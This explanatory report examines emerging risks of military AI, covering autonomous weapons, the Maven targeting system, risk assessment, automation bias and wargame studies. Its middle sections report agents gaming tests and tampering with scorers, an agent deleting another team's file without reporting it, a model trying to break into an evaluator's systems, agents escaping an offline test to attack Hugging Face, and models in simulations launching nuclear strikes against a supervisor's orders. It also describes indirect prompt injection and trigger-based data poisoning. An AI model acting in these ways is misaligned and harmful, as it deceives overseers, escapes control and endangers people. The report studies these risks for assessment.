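# Managing emerging types of risk in military AI

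## Military AI and what counts as an emerging risk

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from weapons to planning and logistics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also lists cyber operations, surveillance and intelligence analysis in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) gives examples that predate chatbots, including Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound and a planning tool that scheduled logistics for American forces in the first Gulf War. The newer difficulty is that armed forces now deploy systems knowing only part of what could go wrong with them.

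American documents from late 2026 often use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change in September 2026. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) then renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term does not reflect a technical milestone or change any existing regulation.

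### Weapons, advisers and general-purpose models

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, has nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and software compares the measurement with a stored "target profile". If the two match, the weapon attacks. The person who activated it will often not know what it will hit, or when or where. This uncertainty is central to the case for a treaty in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

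Warships have carried such weapons for decades. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, can search for, track and fire on them by itself when its crew sets it to automatic. Dozens of countries have used close-in weapons of this kind, according to Maas and colleagues. The definition does not require machine learning, and the ICRC counts even landmines as unsophisticated examples.

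Except for landmines, militaries mostly limit autonomous weapons to situations where a mistake is unlikely to hit a civilian. They use them against missiles, radars and warships, install many of the weapons in fixed positions, keep civilians out of the area, and have an operator watching who can usually stop the attack. Any safety record these weapons have is therefore due to the restrictions on their use as much as to the weapons themselves.

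A decision-support system gives people analysis or recommendations but does not itself act. The best-known one in current use is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a platform that combines intelligence feeds (179 at one US command in 2024) on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite video with yellow boxes. A user picks a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result, all without changing programs.

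Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to an official's conference remarks covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS also cites an exercise series in 2023 and 2024 in which roughly 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War.

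These are measures of speed and staffing, not of error rates or how carefully people checked the yellow boxes. The danger is automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

General-purpose models are AI models, such as large language models, that can do many tasks they weren't specifically built to do. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Unal and Richard (2024) contrast them with narrow systems that do a single task, such as recognising images. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools or machines. Many current agents are built around a general-purpose model.

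The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 and gives staff access to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, mainly for office work. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported an official count of 1.7 million users among 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure within days, so the exact number is unclear. By the spring, staff had built 100,000 agents on the portal, and the Pentagon plans to extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. Stanley worries about whether there is enough computing capacity for this spread: "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity."

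Testing is the more difficult problem for risk assessment. A tester knows what a ship's gun is for, but it is hard to see who could have listed the jobs on which to test 100,000 agents that staff made for their own purposes.

The classes overlap in practice. Maven is a decision-support system, but it contains a general-purpose model and a tool that lets users set up their own assistants. The model was at first Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude. An update can move a product from one class towards another without changing its name or interface.

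### Hazard, severity, probability

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. An image classifier that confuses ambulances with troop carriers is a hazard; the harm would be an attack on an ambulance. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Probability is how likely the harm is over a given period or number of missions, such as a year or a thousand missions.

Risk combines severity and probability, and the simplest way to combine them when both are quantified is to multiply. A one-in-1,000 chance per mission of an accident that kills four people comes to 0.004 expected deaths per mission. A one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that kills 400 comes to the same figure, but few commanders would regard the two risks as equal. Assessors therefore usually keep severity and probability separate for as long as they can.

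A risk type is a class of risks that share a cause and a way of leading to harm. The cause matters because the remedy depends on it. For example, a classifier might mislabel an ambulance because of dust on a lens or because an enemy has tampered with its training data. These are two types of risk, even though the outcome is the same. Cleaning the lens fixes the first fault, but the second may get worse as the enemy learns more.

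Lists of risk types vary by author. Unal and Richard list malfunction, bias, opacity, strategic risks, and risks from combining AI with other technologies. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, finds no universally accepted risk framework for military AI, so one defence ministry may track a hazard that is missing from another's forms.

A risk is emerging if its type is new or if nobody can yet estimate its probability from experience.

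### What assessors know, and what they do not

Aircraft accidents are close to the ideal case of a known type of risk with a known rate. The US Air Force has for decades tracked serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours for each type of aircraft. In an invented example, one type has long had two losses per 100,000 hours and its fleet will fly 50,000 hours next year, so planners should expect about one loss. If accidents are independent and the rate holds, the chance of no losses that year is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. Nobody can predict which aircraft will crash, but the air force can budget for replacements and notice when the rate climbs.

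Deception of an autonomous weapon is a well-known type of risk, but how often it will succeed is unknown. The ICRC names hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and argues that such factors make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Even a thousand test-range trials without a failure are weak evidence of how a weapon will withstand deception in war, because the enemy chooses when to attempt it and has good reason to hold back a trick that works until it matters.

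Examples of a risk type that nobody has listed can only come from history, because naming a current one would list it. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had treated as inert, but the explosion's fast neutrons broke it up and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers would not have caught this by being more cautious about the probabilities of the risks they had listed, because their calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction.

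The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting past cases. He used "uncertainty" for chances that they cannot measure, typically because the cases are too different from one another to be usefully counted together. In one of his examples of risk, a fairly constant proportion of a champagne maker's bottles burst, so the maker enters the breakage as a cost.

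In Knight's terms, the aircraft losses are risk and the spoofing is uncertainty. The lithium case went beyond ordinary uncertainty because the people involved did not know there was a question they couldn't answer.

Knight's distinction holds at least between probabilities that evidence can correct and those that, for now, it cannot. Many statisticians reject the distinction. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, a probability is a degree of belief, revealed by a person's willingness to bet, so anyone who can describe an event can assign it a probability. That is reasonable, but one officer might put the chance of a spoofing attack at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, with no records to settle the disagreement, and neither could assign a probability to an event they had not thought of.

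A known error rate can become outdated, most obviously when new technology is introduced. CSIS reports that language models in Maven can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. This creates a risk of misreading intent, which doesn't exist with software that only detects objects such as trucks.

A new use can have the same effect without new technology. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven began in intelligence work and now also handles data on logistics, supply, readiness and budgets. An error in a munitions count does its damage weeks later, when a unit runs short. People watching for strikes on the wrong building would miss that error.

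The setting can change too. The ICRC (2026) sees militaries loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what targets. A ship's gun may have a record only from open water, but near a coastal town its radar will also pick up airliners and police helicopters. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Garcia warns that systems trained on data from one environment may fail catastrophically in another.

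### An illustration in three stages

One hypothetical example is a target-recommendation tool for an army headquarters. The tool gains abilities in three stages, each adding to the last.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A | An image classifier scans drone pictures and lists possible targets | An analyst checks each picture and decides what goes forward |
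| B | A language model ranks the targets and writes a summary of each | The analyst reads the summaries and opens the pictures when in doubt |
| C | An agent can also direct the drones' sensors and draft strike orders | An officer reads each draft and signs or refuses it |

Much of this illustration has real parallels. Maven already has the image detection and the language model, and Palantir has published an example in which an agent takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. An agent that steers the sensors itself is more speculative.

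The tool does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon at any stage, because a person approves every strike. By stage C, however, the agent influences what evidence exists for the officer to review. Assessors also know less about the tool at each stage. In stage A, they can test the classifier on 2,000 pictures, find 60 errors, and record an error rate of 3 percent, which holds for pictures like those in the test. In stage B, they know that language models sometimes invent or omit facts, but not how often this one will do so with battlefield reports. Stage C may well involve hazards that no one has identified.

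An assessment of such a tool has five steps:

1. Assessors find the risks by listing the hazards and tracing how each could lead to harm.
2. They rate each risk by its severity and its probability, and state openly where they have no basis for a probability.
3. A named official approves the tool or refuses it, and fixes the uses and conditions that an approval covers.
4. Users and testers monitor the tool in service and compare its behaviour with what the approval assumed.
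5. Assessors revise their findings when an assumption fails, or when the tool, its use or its setting changes.

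## How new capabilities produce new types of risk

New capabilities have added types of risk to military AI in at least six ways: general ability, action through tools, contact between agents, pressure on human review, new openings for adversaries, and structural change across many users. Most of the evidence comes from civilian tests of commercial models. Armed forces buy models from some of the same companies, so the mechanisms probably apply to military use too, but the measured rates mostly do not, because how often a model cheats on programming problems is weak evidence of how often it would cheat in a headquarters.

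### A model approved for one task can do others

Each new version of a general-purpose model may gain abilities that the buyer never asked for. For example, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

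Some commentators thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

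The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw.

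Suppose an update gives the language model in stage B of the illustration this kind of skill. The original assessors would have listed wrong rankings and invented facts as risks, but they had no reason to list an attack on the headquarters' own network. Retesting would help only if the testers had the right version. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April under the same name was much better.

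General ability can also be uneven. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning for the European tests could make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them. The example gives assessors a reason not to treat varied training data as proof that a system performs well in all the conditions the data covers.

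### Errors and shortcuts in long tasks

An agent builds each step on the ones before, so its errors can accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, the agent would complete 82 percent of 20-step tasks and 37 percent of 100-step tasks. Real agents do better than this when they catch their own mistakes and worse when one mistake leads to another. An assessment that scored only single answers would measure the 99 percent but not the lower success rates on longer tasks.

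Agents also take forbidden shortcuts, a separate problem from accumulated error. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 software environments and testers ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal also reports rates of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

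The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The results are precise enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to rank models with similar scores.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only the free space would have approved the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for similar shortcuts, including skipping verification steps and tampering with scoring functions.

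More capable models do not reliably behave better. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in hacking exercises with explicit limits on what a model may do, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

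One exercise was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and tried to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. This failure required both general hacking skill and the ability to act.

Although battles lack the automatic scorers used in these tests, headquarters have performance measures, and an agent can satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose. If commanders told the stage C agent to shorten the queue of unresolved detections, it might do so by steering drones away from crowded streets, where detections take longest to resolve. AISI names military decision-making as a setting where unintended actions could be very harmful.

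### Agents that copy one another

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. We cannot tell from an incident like this how much communication between the agents contributed to what happened.

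*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

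When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The increase was largely due to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

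Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30.

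Two results are reasons to avoid general alarm. First, every agent in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, although in a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70 percent against 32 percent). Second, behaviour varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so buyers should not assume that one supplier's models will always behave well.

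All the tasks were programming problems with a single kind of fault, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The most important finding for military use is the difference between 7 percent and 94 percent with the same model and rule. Testing the agent alone would have shown only the 7 percent. The staff-built agents on GenAI.mil could have this problem wherever they share logs or templates. In the illustration, one draft strike order that passed an automatic check with a made-up entry could become the example for later drafts.

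### What a person's approval is worth

Assessors often count an officer's approval as a safeguard without asking how many approvals the officer gives in a day. The Iran campaign involved roughly 340 strikes a day. A single desk reviewing them around the clock would have had just over four minutes for each. Many desks surely shared the work, but officers also have to consider recommendations that never lead to a strike.

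Automation bias is the obvious concern. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested it on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

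People with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after receiving AI advice. They had a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures measure reliance on advice and are only indirect evidence of overreliance.

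The participants in the earlier survey were civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from that survey. The cadets changed their answers less often. The rates were 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the civilians in the paper's summary tables, and 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its main comparison. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent otherwise). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

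This is encouraging, since the cadets responded to evidence of reliability and not to the word "AI". But they got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice, so the raw gap may partly reflect skill at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

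Neither experiment tested people at the end of a night shift, after hundreds of correct recommendations. Each participant judged only ten pictures. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable model could therefore make its human reviewer worse at catching its errors.

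Military operators have made mistakes both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the units usually left the automatic settings on. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Telling officers to distrust automated systems is therefore not a general remedy.

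### New openings for an adversary

Enemies have always tried to deceive sensors, but the method depends on the software's inputs. At stage A of the illustration, an enemy must change how a vehicle looks from above. At stage B, a language model also reads reports, so a sentence planted in a captured document could work as an instruction to the model, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. At stage C, the same sentence could redirect a drone. An assessor at stage A would have considered false information the worst risk from enemy documents.

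An enemy can corrupt a model before anyone deploys it, by planting examples in public data that its developers are likely to collect for training. The model might then behave normally until it encounters a chosen phrase or pattern. Ordinary acceptance tests would miss this unless the testers happened to include the trigger.

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8 percent of them. Success rates ranged from 0.3 percent against the most resistant model to 11.4 percent against the least resistant. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

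An enemy can practise attacks on the commercial version of a model, or on a downloadable one, and then use the best attack once against a classified military system. It would rarely get 1,000 attempts at the classified system itself, or see clearly which ones worked. A buyer also cannot assume that a model that behaves well in other ways will resist attack. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, even though they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

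### Harmless adoptions that add up

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes structural risks from accidents and misuse. A structural risk arises when a technology changes people's incentives in ways that can lead to harm, even if every system works and nobody intends the harm.

A simple game shows how new capabilities produce new types of risk. Two rival armies each choose between careful and fast review of targets. An army gains 2 points if it is faster than its rival and loses 2 if it is slower. Fast review also loses it 1 point through extra mistakes. Against a careful rival, an army scores 1 by going fast and 0 by staying careful. Against a fast rival, it loses 1 by going fast and 2 by staying careful. Both armies therefore go fast and lose 1 point each, when each would have scored 0 if both had stayed careful.

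Although the numbers are invented, some of the pressure is real. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty adds to the competition, because officials who cannot tell how well AI weapons will work may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. In cybersecurity, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports a warning from the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Defenders who believe this warning have a reason to automate their responses sooner.

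Shared suppliers create another structural risk. If 100 units use tools that all run on the same model, one faulty update can disable or mislead every unit at once, even if each unit's own assessment was sound. If the tools were unrelated, a fault in one would be a local problem.

The evidence for this route is weaker than for the others because researchers can't run a controlled trial on two armies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how risks accumulate across tools, organisations and social networks, but it doesn't cover military uses. Simulated crises provide more direct evidence. An approval process will usually miss the problem because it examines one system in one army, while the harm comes from how several armies respond to each other.

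### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Assessors can prepare for abilities that grow smoothly by extending a trend line. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected cases in which abilities seemed not to grow this way. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

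Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. If a task requires 20 correct steps and gives no partial credit, a model that gets 80 percent of steps right will succeed about 1 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 12 percent at 90 percent accuracy per step, 36 percent at 95, and 82 percent at 99. Steady improvement in the skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. On a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. With partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic results improved smoothly.

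Later work supports neither side completely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their overall error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that giving smaller models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this made it possible to predict the results of models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

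The argument that sudden jumps in capability are a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring offers limited reassurance for risk assessment. All-or-nothing scoring is the right measure of harm because an attacker needs the whole exploit to work. Step-by-step scores give better warning because they rise earlier. But people can only track these scores for tasks they have already chosen to measure, so the scores can't warn of hazards that nobody has thought of.

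Benchmark scores can also hide a jump in capability. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had seemed no better than GPT-5.5 partly because both models scored near the top of the older benchmarks. Harder tests showed the difference between them.

Even a familiar trend can change between scheduled reviews. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that to 4.7 months. That revision raises the implied yearly increase from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new pace or a single jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Mythos was roughly as capable as its size and date would predict, but had still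 crossed a threshold where its hacking skills became frightening. An approval that assumes a model is below such a threshold may therefore fail even if the trend continues unchanged.

### Old risks in new form

Not all of these risks are new. Staff have always gamed performance targets, spies have always planted false documents, and arms races are older than computers. Assessors should record a new type of risk when the existing safeguard no longer acts on the cause, even if the outcome looks familiar. Where the safeguard still acts on the cause, the risk is an old one that may need more of the same safeguard.

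| Failure | Existing safeguard | Does it still act on the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A model attacks the network it runs on | Limits on access and permissions | Yes, if they hold against the model's current skill |
| An agent copies a forbidden shortcut | A reviewer rejects the work | Only partly, because other agents can still see the shortcut |
| A planted sentence gives the model an instruction | Analysts check whether the document is true | No, because the model may act on it before they finish |
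| Rivals cut their review time | Each army approves its own systems | No, because every system can pass |

By this test, hacking from inside is mostly an old risk that could now do more damage. Armed forces already use access controls to guard against disloyal insiders, and the same kind of control stopped the model that tried to break into AISI's systems. Copied cheating is newer. In an office, rejecting bad work usually discourages others from imitating it, but in Vaid's experiments about a third of the agents cheated after seeing work that the reviewer had almost always rejected. A better safeguard might be to keep rejected work out of the shared record.

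A check that can address the cause of an error at one stage of a tool may not do so at another. At stage B of the illustration, an officer who suspects a wrong recommendation can open the drone pictures, and that check acts on the cause. At stage C, the agent has chosen where the drones looked, so the officer can study every picture and still miss the bus just outside the frame.

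## What simulated crises show about AI and escalation

Escalation is a shift to a more serious kind of conflict, for example from threats to shooting, or from conventional to nuclear weapons. People feared that AI would make crises between states more violent before there was any evidence for it. Since 2024, researchers have tested the idea by letting language models make the decisions in simulated crises. Few other emerging risks of military AI have been tested in as many experiments.

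### From a fault to a wider conflict

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution paper, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In the illustration, the stage C agent could take two countries through all four:

1. Initiation: the agent mistakes a neighbouring country's border patrol for a raiding party and drafts a strike order.
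2. Action: an officer signs the order and a drone fires.
3. Effect: the strike kills six border guards.
4. Response: the neighbour believes the attack was deliberate and shells the drone's base.

The agent's mistake is a technical failure. Sisson lists three types: model errors that engineers can identify, model errors that they cannot, and natural interference with a signal. A crisis can also begin when a government, or someone acting without its authority, uses a working system to disrupt or destroy something. The neighbour sees only the drone strike, so it cannot easily tell whether a software error or an order caused it.

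The response can start the cycle again, especially if the responding side also relies on AI. Suppose that each violent act provokes another with probability *q*, regardless of what came before. The expected number of acts is then 1/(1 − *q*), which is 2 when *q* is 0.5 and 5 when *q* is 0.8. If AI advice made retaliation somewhat more likely, it could therefore make crises much worse without starting any of them. Most of the experiments concern this last phase, recording how a model responds to another state, and provide little evidence of how often a system would fail initially.

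### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which eight copies of a language model each ran an invented country for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, after an invasion, and after a cyberattack), with 10 runs of each combination.

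Each action counted toward a country's escalation score, with −2 points for a de-escalating action, 0 for an ordinary one, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. In the neutral situation, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount in any situation, although most of the rises between the first and last turns were not significant either. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted these jumps.

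GPT-3.5 made about 1.2 nuclear attacks per run in the neutral situation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear attack for 7 percent of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

The average escalation score is a poor guide to danger. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 scored 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44, because GPT-4 took many more non-violent escalating steps. But GPT-4 committed no violence, while Llama-2-Chat averaged six violent actions per run and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

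*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game. Players first set the rules for a new AI weapon that protects an American carrier group. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players choose what to do next.

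GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models were no better as substitutes for people. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

Expert teams that de-escalated in their first move turned aggressive in their second with a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4, 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o. The margin of error for the experts was about 15 percentage points either way.

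The models were also poor at playing particular people. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath and found no significant difference in what the teams did. An army would probably learn little from using such a model to predict a particular foreign leader's decisions.

### What newer models do

These models have since been superseded, but the question remains open. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1. In simulations, some of these models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

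Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

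Tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use, featured in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only in games without deadlines would have made it look restrained. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

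Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it by accident in the other two. Under the game's rules, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne sometimes writes as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to go that far. It also notes that both games ended at once, which left no chance to respond after learning that the escalation was unintended. Still, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the further a player has already escalated, the smaller the error needed to cause disaster.

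In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision about whether to launch a nuclear strike. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expected it to win. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the language and the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless its side was losing badly.

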